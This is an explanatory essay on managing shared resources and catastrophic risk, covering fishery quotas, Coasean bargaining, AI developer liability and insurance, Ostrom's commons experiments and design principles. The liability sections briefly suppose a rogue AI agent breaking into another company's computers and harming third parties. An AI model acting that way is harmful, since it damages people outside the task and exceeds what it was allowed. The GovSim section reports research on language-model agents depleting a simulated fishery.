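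The best-known evidence that tradable quotas protect fish is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Costello, Gaines and Lynham. They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had tradable quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003, instead of more than a quarter.

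Governments did not choose at random which fisheries would get quotas, so those fisheries may have been healthier or better run to begin with. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but only with the data they had. Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left. Tradable quotas come with a limit on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the limit and how much from dividing it up.

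*Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk et al., 2012) covered 345 fish stocks and compared the effect of a catch limit with the effect of dividing that limit into shares. Where fisheries restricted only effort, for example by limiting days at sea, 41% of stocks were overexploited, compared with 13% under a catch limit for the whole fleet and 9% where individuals or groups held shares of the limit. This suggests that most of the protection against overexploitation comes from the limit, which a public authority sets and enforces, rather than from the shares. However, neither had a detectable effect on the amount of fish in the sea, and differences between regions mattered more than any other factor examined.

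Quotas also don't remove the temptation Hardin described, since a boat owner with 1% of the quota bears only about 1% of the damage from secretly landing an extra tonne. The fishery still needs inspectors, who can make mistakes or take bribes.

### Bargaining over harm

Markets can also restrain pollution and other harms if the people involved can make a deal. Most economists had concluded that a factory owner should be liable when the factory's smoke harmed its neighbours. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory, and asked which harm was more serious.

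The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) uses the example of a paper mill and a town that share a river. Suppose the mill's waste costs the town 100 a year and a filter would cost the mill 60 a year. If the town has a right to clean water, the mill installs the filter because that is cheaper than paying the town 100 to put up with the waste. If the mill has a right to dump, the town can pay it between 60 and 100 to install the filter, and both come out ahead. The river ends up clean either way, but each side is richer if it holds the right. If the filter cost 150, the mill would keep dumping whoever held the right, and that would be cheaper overall.

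Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It requires clear rights, parties who know what is at stake, an enforceable agreement and bargaining that costs almost nothing. Coase stressed that bargaining is often expensive. If negotiating the filter deal costs 50, the town and the mill will not pursue it, because it saves only 40 a year. It then matters a great deal who holds the right, since a mill with a right to dump will keep dumping.

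Bargaining gets harder as the number of victims grows. If the mill holds the right to dump and the waste costs each of 1,000 households 0.1, every household is tempted to let the others pay the mill not to dump. If the households hold the right and the mill needs everyone's consent, any one of them can hold out for more money. People who do not know they are in danger, or who are not born yet, cannot bargain.

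Most potential victims of an AI accident cannot bargain with the developer because they have no dealings with it before the accident. Liability can take the place of a bargain, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to be careful.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Liability works less well when a firm cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose an AI developer is worth 100, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10 a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for 5 a year is worth the money for society. But the developer can lose only the 100 it has, so its own expected loss is 1 a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

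Liability gives developers too little reason to prevent accidents if they couldn't pay for all the harm, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A developer that could pay for only a tenth of the harm from an accident would count only that tenth when deciding how much to spend on safety. The problem gets worse if victims have trouble proving who harmed them. If only half of such accidents led to a successful claim, the same developer would count only a twentieth of the harm. Larger companies can pay for larger accidents, but no company could pay for one that killed millions of people.

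One reply is to make developers buy insurance for the full 1,000. An insurer would charge at least 10 a year to cover a developer that skips the precaution and far less to cover one that takes it. The developer can then save nearly 10 by spending 5, so it takes the precaution.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. That would be worse than liability alone, under which the developer at least counted a tenth of the harm. The insurer also has to be able to pay 1,000 if the accident happens, and it has little past experience for estimating the 1%. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks and proposes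 four government policies to build up an insurance market.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, set up their own insurer. Because each developer would lose money through another's carelessness, they would enforce safety standards and review one another's incidents. They also know the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. However, five developers worth 100 each could raise at most 500 between them, which would cover only half of a loss of 1,000. They might also agree on standards that suit them all but leave outsiders exposed to harm.

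Another reply is punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. They are useless after a catastrophe, because the developer would have nothing left to pay them with. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that courts add them in cases of lesser harm where the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe.

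Suppose the developer's carelessness also creates a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that causes 10 in harm. The expected harm from both kinds of accident is 11 a year, but with ordinary damages the developer expects to pay only 2. If courts add 90 in punitive damages for every minor accident, the developer expects to pay 10 a year for minor accidents and 1 for the catastrophe, which equals the total expected harm.

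The award depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right addition would be 9 instead of 90. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional. The 90 in the example is nine times the ordinary damages, already close to that limit. The approach also fails if the catastrophe comes without any minor accidents beforehand.

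### Regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that governments create a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. Because the regulators would compete for clients, they would have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's targets. They could also pay for technical staff whom a government agency might struggle to hire.

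Companies might prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by withdrawing the licences of regulators that miss their targets.

That is hard to do when the target is a rare disaster. If a good regulator oversees five developers and keeps each one's yearly risk at 1%, there is about a 61% chance that a decade will pass without an accident. If a lax regulator lets the risk double, the chance is still about 36%. The government cannot tell the two regulators apart by waiting for accidents, so it has to examine how each one tests its clients' models, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from the market.

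The small number of developers weakens the case further. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, nonetheless adopted part of the idea. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Commerce Department official would license and oversee independent verification organisations. The official would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, which leaves private bodies less freedom to write their own rules than Hadfield and Clark intended.

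### The law in late 2026

Liability for AI is popular among American officials who oppose other rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. But few court decisions establish who pays when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to complete a task, causes damage. Courts have also said little about how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and a user who instructed the agent.

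Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and much of the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability removes that burden, because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers. It would also let victims sue as a group and void contracts that shift a developer's losses to someone else. Developers might ask for protection from lawsuits in return for following federal safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues against such protection. The argument has some force in the worked example, where the protection would reduce the share of harm that the developer takes into account from a tenth to nothing.

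The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and does not require proof of negligence. It compensates only individuals, so a company could not use it if a rogue agent broke into its systems.

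Congress had not passed any of the American proposals by early December 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

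The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House released as a discussion draft in December, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would partly settle who pays when an agent breaks into another company's computers. But a developer worth 100 still could not pay for a loss of 1,000, so for the largest accidents, liability would need to be combined with compulsory insurance or rules that prevent the accident.

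## What promises and penalties achieve in experiments

Liability and property rights depend on courts, and Hobbes thought agreements would fail without some such power to enforce them. Ostrom and colleagues tested this in 1992 with the token game, in which eight people divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. In some sessions the players could talk, in others they could pay to fine one another, and in others they could do both.

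Standard game theory predicts that neither promises nor fines will help. In the last round, nobody has any future cooperation to protect, so a self-interested player will break any promise. The others can foresee that, which makes a promise worthless in the second-to-last round too, and so on back to the first. The theory also predicts that each player will leave fining to someone else, because whoever imposes a fine pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour.

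### Discussion without enforcement

In the sessions with repeated discussion, players played the first ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their computers to discuss face to face what to do, then went back and invested in private. After each round they saw the group's total investment but not each player's, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but not who.

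Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned close to 100 percent of the maximum surplus when they could talk, compared with 37 percent when they could not. Players who had made agreements invested more than they had agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions. Ostrom reports that groups whose members had 25 tokens each averaged 62 percent when they could talk, compared with slightly below zero when they could not, and that players broke 13 percent of their promises.

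The payoffs help explain why promises held better in the 10-token version. Suppose a group agrees on the best total of 36 tokens, and one player promises to invest 4 but then invests whatever amount earns the most. With 10 tokens, the cheat invests all 10 and gains 39 units, while the other seven players lose a combined 48. With 25 tokens, the cheat invests 20 and gains 64, while the others lose a combined 128. A single cheat therefore reduces the group's surplus by about 3 percent in the 10-token version and 20 percent in the 25-token version.

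Players who discovered a breach complained indignantly at the next discussion. Ostrom writes that a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to change the culprit's behaviour, even though the other players did not know who it was. Groups that could talk only once had no later chance to complain or repair the agreement, and they earned about 55 percent of the maximum in the 25-token version.

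### Fines without an agreement

The experimenters tested fines in the 25-token version, where cheating was more of a problem. After ten rounds in which players could see each investment, they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They did so many times, although the theory predicts they never would. They fined more when the fee was low and when each cent of it bought a larger fine.

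Fines without discussion raised the groups' return to 39 percent of the maximum, but the fees and fines, which nobody in the group received, wiped out the gain. If one player paid 5 cents to fine another 20 cents, the group lost 25 cents and came out ahead only if the fine prevented more than 25 cents' worth of overuse later.

These groups had never agreed on a limit, so a player could be fined without learning how much investment the others would have accepted. After being fined, some players also took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" by fining people who had invested little, whom they suspected of having fined them. Such fines do the same damage as the mistaken fines in Ostrom's model of an enforcement agency.

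Fines were far more useful when groups had one discussion beforehand. Groups that talked once and could then fine one another earned 85 percent of the maximum, or 69 percent after subtracting fees and fines.

### Penalties that groups chose themselves

For the last design, the experimenters recalled people who had already played both the basic game and the version with fines. Each group held what Ostrom calls a "constitutional convention" to decide how much to invest, whether to allow fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted fines, which ranged from 10 cents to a dollar. Those four groups earned 93 percent of the maximum, or 90 percent after paying for enforcement. The two groups that rejected fines earned 56 percent, and their members broke 42 percent of their promises.

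| Design (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum surplus | After fees and fines | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | −3% | – | – |
| One discussion | about 55% | – | – |
| Repeated discussion | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines only | 39% | gain wiped out | – |
| One discussion, then fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 69% | – |
| One discussion, group adopts its own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
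| One discussion, group declines fines | 56% | – | 42% |

Enforcement cost the four groups only 3 percentage points of the maximum, compared with 16 for groups using the experimenters' fines. The four groups had agreed on what to punish and had few breaches.

It is harder to say how much of their success came from choosing their own fines. Players already inclined to cooperate may have been more willing to adopt fines, and players who meant to cheat had a reason to oppose them. The four groups also had more practice than those in the earlier designs. A fairer test compares the two designs in which the experimenters decided whether groups had fines. After one discussion, groups earned about 55 percent without fines and 69 percent with them, even after paying for enforcement.

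Promises can therefore work without force, contrary to what Hobbes claimed, at least among a few people playing for small sums. But force helps when the temptation to break a promise is large, as he thought. In the groups that did best, the players could penalize one another.

### Later tests of punishment

Players in the token game cannot deplete the resource, so Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State University built a game in which players could. They moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back only if enough other tokens remained nearby. Players who could talk preserved more of the resource and earned more, while fines did not help when players could not talk (*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, university news release, 2010).

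Cason and Gangadharan (2016) went further in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, finding that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not players could make informal agreements. The agreements themselves worked well. Many of the earlier experiments in which punishment succeeded had used a simpler public goods game, where each contributed token brings the group the same return. Their game was closer to a real commons because the return changed with the total. It may be harder to know whom to punish in such a game, since the right amount for one player depends on what the others do.

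That result conflicts with the 1992 experiments, where fines improved on the results of a single discussion. A much larger study, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), suggests that both results could be right. It varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could talk, in 360 combinations with 7,100 participants. Depending on the combination, allowing punishment changed the players' welfare by anything from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent reduction, so an experiment with one set of rules is weak evidence about punishment in general. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect.

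The effect of punishment also depends on who is playing. According to *Punishment strategies across societies*, punishment makes cooperation flourish in societies where people mostly use it against free riders. In less cooperative societies, some people also punish generous contributors (antisocial punishment), and cooperation suffers.

When players stand to gain different amounts from cooperating, most groups that talk still agree to treat everyone almost equally. They keep to the agreement but earn much less than they could, because the most productive arrangement would have treated them unequally.

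### Villages in Colombia

Villagers who used local forests in rural Colombia behaved much as students had in the laboratory. The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a version of the game in schoolhouses with more than 200 villagers, who decided how much time to spend harvesting trees. They took too much when they could not talk and less when they could.

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), by Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis, then compared discussion with a rule imposed from outside. People in ten villages first played ten rounds without talking. In five villages, they could then talk face to face. In the other five, the experimenters announced that nobody could spend more than the best amount of time in the forest. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and anyone found over the limit paid a penalty that the other players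 did not see.

The villagers under the outside rule harvested more than those who could talk. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for others. In the silent rounds, villagers had balanced their own interests against the group's, but once the rule was in force, their choices came closer to pure self-interest.

The rule was also weak. In Ostrom's enforcement model, a penalty that an inspector imposes one time in 16 has to exceed 16 times what a villager gains by cheating to deter it, even if the inspector never makes a mistake. The experiment did not test a strictly enforced rule, or a weak one that the villagers had first discussed. But a government that can rarely afford to send an inspector would also enforce its rule weakly, and it may do better to help villagers meet than to announce a limit.

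### What the experiments leave out

Some evidence suggests that people behave in these games as they do in life. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a public goods game with fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in the game also fished with wider-meshed nets, which let young fish escape.

The stakes in the laboratory were tiny, however. In the example above, a player who breaks the agreement gains less than a dollar, and a scolding may be enough to outweigh that. A scolding would probably not deter a company that stood to gain millions. The groups were also small enough for everyone to speak and to hear the others promise. Thousands of fishers cannot all meet and talk before each season, and a breach by one of them would be hard to notice in the total catch.

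No player in the token game could gain a permanent lead, because everyone received the same number of tokens at the start of each round. A cheat could not use the profit from one round to take more in the next or to drive the others out. The results are therefore a poor guide to races in which the winner keeps the prize. Other experiments have modelled such races directly.

The experimenters also did some of a sovereign's work by measuring each investment correctly, collecting every fine and preventing players from robbing or threatening one another. The players showed that they could agree on limits and punish breaches without orders from above, but real users of a commons must also measure what each person takes and protect those who report cheating.

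### Games played by language models

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, AI agents built on language models fish from a shared lake and talk between catches until the fish run out or 12 simulated months pass. Few of the models tested at the time kept the fishery alive, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write binding rules as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs with rule-making and 52.5 percent without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five, the figures were 2.5 percent and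 zero. The agents often proposed expelling a member to reduce the catch but usually voted against it. When Rehm replayed one such vote, the law passed 8 percent of the time if the ballot named the victim and 55 percent if the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents voted to distribute it and so had no need to expel anyone. None of the eight models in the study was among the strongest available in late 2026, so better ones may govern themselves more successfully.

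## How long-lived commons govern themselves

Some groups of farmers and fishers have governed shared resources under their own rules for centuries. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* compares mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines with groups whose self-governance had failed.

She first hoped to find the particular rules that make a commons last, but the rules varied too much. She and her colleagues counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what people could take, and could not tie success to any particular set. She therefore looked for more general regularities and arrived at eight, which she called design principles:

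1. **Clear boundaries.** People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Rules that fit.** Limits suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start low and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
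6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. **Recognition.** Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises.** In larger systems, small governing bodies work inside larger ones, each handling problems of its own scale.

### Who may take what

Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has had written rules for its shared pastures since the fifteenth century. A rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting reported in 1976 that the villagers still enforced it. A family's winter hay comes largely from its own meadows, so the rule caps its herd, and nobody can profit by buying extra cows in spring. The rule is also easy to check, because someone has to count each family's cows at the start of the summer anyway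 to work out its share of the cheese.

Törbel also denied grazing rights to outsiders who bought land there. Without such a boundary, villagers who held back would only have left more grass for newcomers. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns on the beach under elaborate rules but could not stop the number of large nets from growing. There was only enough work for 20 or 30 nets, but the villagers owned 100. Each net cost about three times a household's yearly income, yet the average net was used only seven times in 1971. Some fishers asked officials to enforce a national limit on nets, but others persuaded the officials not to.

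A rule can also fail because it does not suit the place. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes a forest in Dhulikhel, Nepal, where the municipality banned villagers from taking anything, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs they had always collected. Few people obeyed, and the forest came under heavy pressure. People who help write a rule are less likely to forbid something everyone needs, and they can change it when conditions change. In Törbel, all citizens vote on the village statutes.

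The second principle also covers fairness. Törbel's cattle owners usually contribute work or fees in proportion to the number of cows they send up. When villagers need timber, a forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks, so nobody gains by making one stack bigger.

### Watching one another at the canal

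Around Valencia, Spain, farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order. Each farmer takes as much as the crops need, without wasting any, and then the next one opens a gate. Anyone who is not ready has to wait for the next round, so farmers stand by their gates as their turns approach. While they wait, they will notice if the farmer ahead wastes water. The farmer who is irrigating will also notice if the next one starts early. Policing one another in this way takes the farmers almost no extra effort. Ostrom adds that people who watch their neighbours also learn whether most of them are obeying the rules, which helps them decide whether to keep obeying.

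The farmers also hire guards and can replace those who do the job badly. Cox and colleagues describe another forest in Nepal, Jylachitti, where households paid two guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no say over them, and people took too much wood. The two forests also had different rules, so the guards may not explain the whole difference.

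Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar irrigation system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards began about two-thirds of the cases and farmers began the rest. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances. No one knows how many thefts the guards missed, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would be only about 3%.

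### Why the first fine can be low

Most fines in Castellón were a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. If a fine deters only when it exceeds the gain from cheating, these fines were far too small, because a farmer who could save a crop by stealing water would gladly have paid one.

The low fines make more sense if the farmers were in something like an assurance game, willing to wait their turn as long as the others did. A farmer fined a few pennies learns that the guards are paying attention and that the neighbours probably can't get away with theft either. A heavy fine would show the same thing, but it might also turn a farmer who broke the rules once, in a desperate week, against the whole system.

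In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people cutting poles on the common land before the official opening day. They included the heads of leading households, who thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. In such villages, penalties for repeat offenders could rise as far as banishment.

A low fine can backfire if people treat it as a price. In an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a small fine. That fine was the same however often a parent was late, whereas a penalty that rises with each offence is harder to treat as a price. Villagers who break the rules also lose the good opinion of neighbours they will deal with for the rest of their lives, which may matter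 more than the fine.

Low fines are also unsuitable when one breach can do great harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes and take water was so strong that all the men patrolled together every night, watching the guards as well as one another.

### Disputes, governments and larger systems

Even a simple rule leads to arguments. If each household must send one person to clean the canal for a day, someone will send a child and someone else will leave at noon. If nobody settles such cases, the households that send strong workers will feel cheated and stop sending them. Valencia's farmers take their disputes to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, where elected canal officials hear cases without lawyers and decide at once. At Chilika Lake in India, fishing communities and newcomers had no workable way to settle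 who could fish, and four people were shot in the conflict in 1999.

Governments can undermine local rules without meaning to. In the 1970s the Turkish government encouraged some fishers in Bodrum to build trawlers, and it rarely enforced the law requiring trawlers to stay three miles from shore. A local cooperative tried to mediate between the trawler crews and the small-boat fishers, but it had disappeared by 1983. By then six groups were competing for the same fish, and fishers on the larger boats could no longer make a living there. Ostrom also blames the number of fishers and their conflicting interests, so better law enforcement might not have been enough.

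The last principle matters when a problem is too big for one group. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation groups share a dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys every year, sometimes three or four times. Rebuilding it takes several hundred people, and the largest group has only 73 members. Each group runs its own canals, while a federation decides when to rebuild and assigns each work team a section of the dam. In 1980 members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid work and turned up for 94% of them. In the Swiss Alps, by contrast, herders overgrazed some pastures that several villages used without common rules.

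### The pumping race under Los Angeles

No one knows who proposed the rules in Törbel or Valencia, or who opposed them. The groundwater basins under Los Angeles are much better documented, because Ostrom and a fellow student, Louis Weschler, followed events there in the 1950s and 1960s. The basins are beds of sand and gravel that store rainwater. If people pump out more than the rain replaces, the water level falls and pumping costs rise for everyone. Near the coast, seawater can also seep in and ruin the basin.

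California law encouraged people to pump groundwater. People who owned land above a basin had first claim to its water, while cities and water companies that piped it elsewhere could take only the surplus. But anyone who openly took water beyond the surplus for five years gained a right that outranked the landowners' claim. No one had measured the basins, so no one knew whether there was a surplus. Landowners would lose in court if they sued while some surplus remained or after the five years had passed. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping later.

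In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined, so it had the most to gain from saving the basin. After failing to negotiate a voluntary cut, it sued them in 1937. As Chief Justice Gibson recounted in *City of Pasadena v. City of Alhambra* (1949), the trial court asked a state water agency to determine the facts. This took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. The agency found that people were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, while the basin could safely supply 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

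Everyone now had the same estimate of the shortage, 7,500 acre-feet, and knew that the judge would make someone bear it, but the law was too unclear for anyone to be sure who. Ostrom illustrates the choice with rounded figures, in which the two sides pump 30,000 acre-feet and must cut back to 22,000.

| | Landowners | Cities and water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
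| Judge favours landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours cities and companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts in proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

If the two rulings were equally likely, the landowners could expect 8,000 from a trial and the cities and companies 14,000. A proportional cut gave the cities and companies slightly less than 14,000, but it spared them a long trial and the risk of losing 8,000.

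Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping in proportion. One lawyer represented 16 of them, which helped. The agreement treated all the parties as having gained rights against one another through years of overpumping, an idea called mutual prescription. According to the Arroyo Seco Foundation's *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication*, the agreement reduced each party's right by about a third, so that the total matched what the basin could supply. The judge adopted the agreement in December 1944 and appointed the state agency as "watermaster" to check how much everyone pumped. One company held out and appealed, but the California Supreme Court upheld the settlement in 1949.

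### A slower settlement in West Basin

West Basin was harder to settle because it had about 500 pumpers and borders the ocean. Pumpers near the coast stood to lose their wells long before those inland. Many people dismissed salt in the coastal wells as a local problem until a survey in 1944 found no natural barrier that would stop the sea. The larger pumpers then formed an association to share information and discuss a cut in pumping. Three of them also sued in 1945, and the case expanded in 1949 to include several hundred additional parties, according to *California Water Service Co. v. Edward Sidebotham & Son*.

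The state's investigators found that the basin could safely supply only 30,000 acre-feet a year. By 1952 people were taking 90,000, and even supporters of a settlement thought a two-thirds cut was impossible. The association's engineers judged that a cut of 25 to 30 percent would do no serious economic harm, so its negotiators proposed that everyone return to the rights they had established by 1949, about 64,000 acre-feet in total. The agreement would take effect only if the holders of 80 percent of those rights signed it and the court approved, so nobody risked cutting back alone. By November 1954, enough holders had signed to meet the 80 percent threshold.

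The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and increased its pumping, which saved it at least $100,000 while its neighbours bought more expensive imported water. The association gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on its executive committee, but the city still would not join. In 1961 the court imposed the final settlement on every party, including Hawthorne, which appealed and lost. The case cost about $3 million, ten times as much as the one in Raymond Basin. Pumpers in neighbouring Central Basin learned from the case, so they paid for their own survey and agreed on the general terms before going to court in 1962. They finished in four years for about $450,000.

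The limit in West Basin was still more than twice what the basin could safely supply. To make up the difference, voters in the two basins created a public district in 1959 that taxes pumping and pays for water to refill the basins. Some of that water goes into a line of wells along the coast, where it keeps seawater out of the groundwater.

Compliance with the settlements has been very high. Each year the watermaster tells every pumper how much all the others took. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its share in West Basin, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to its activities, and the company soon began to comply.

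### What the court contributed

Ostrom emphasises that the pumpers wrote these settlements themselves, but they did so under pressure from a court. Pasadena sued after failing to get a voluntary cut, and the others could then no longer keep things as they were by refusing to agree. The court also ordered the measurement that everyone accepted, and in West Basin only a court could make Hawthorne stop. The settlements therefore had the kind of enforcement that Hobbes thought covenants needed.

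San Bernardino County shows that a court is not enough. It has 15 groundwater basins, some of them connected. In 1966 a new public agency sued to settle water rights for the whole region, treating it as one basin and negotiating mainly with the largest pumpers. People disagreed about whether all of the basins were short of water. The agency called overpumping an "unquestionable fact" in 1964, the same year the state reported that two of the larger basins were not overpumped. The pumpers had no association in which to discuss this, and the agency suspended the case in 1974 after several bitter recall elections. Most of the parties negotiated limits only after the city of Barstow began another lawsuit in 1990, and a court approved those limits in 1996.

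Courts can also make a race worse. Under the Raymond Basin ruling, a pumper's share depended on past use, and the Water Education Foundation describes a "race to the pump house" in other basins as users tried to build up their records before anyone sued. In West Basin, the rights that pumpers could claim grew by 44 percent between 1944 and 1949, though population and industry were growing too. Any group that plans to allocate shares of a future limit according to past use gives users the same incentive to increase their use early, unless it picks a base year that has already passed.

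### Evidence from many commons

The political scientist Shui Yan Tang compared 47 irrigation systems that other researchers had described. Of the 25 that farmers managed, 18 performed well, or 72 percent. A later summary says that 40 percent of the 12 government-run systems performed well, but it also gives the number as seven, which would be 58 percent. The farmer-managed systems did better by either figure. But 12 government-run systems are too few to show by how much, and governments may have taken on the more difficult projects.

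Cox and colleagues tested the design principles using 77 cases from studies published after Ostrom's book. For each case, they recorded which principles were present and whether the users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
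| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
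| Recognition by government | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common wherever a principle was present. The pattern is especially strong for monitors who answer to the users and weakest for nesting, where chance could more easily explain it. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so each row covers only part of the sample. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, though they followed the original authors' judgement where it differed from their own.

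Some critics found the first principle too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping zones and have no fixed borders. Even so, most of these critics were not defending open access.

The table also doesn't show what caused the success. People who already trust one another may find it easier both to protect a forest and to set up a court. A forest's condition can also affect how people govern it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble.

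Randomised trials avoid this problem. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues reported in 2021 on trials that introduced community monitoring to 400 communities in six countries. Monitoring modestly reduced the use of shared resources, even though outsiders had proposed it. The trials provide better evidence of cause, but they tested only one of the eight principles and lasted about a year.

### Limits of the evidence

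Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted, so the features they share can include some that made no difference. She also looked at failures, such as Mawelle and Bodrum, and most of them lacked several of the principles. In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), she acknowledges that many communities fail to prevent overuse even when they are free to govern themselves. The later cases in the table are a fairer test because she did not use them to write the principles. But researchers do not choose villages at random, and a commons that collapsed long ago may have left no records.

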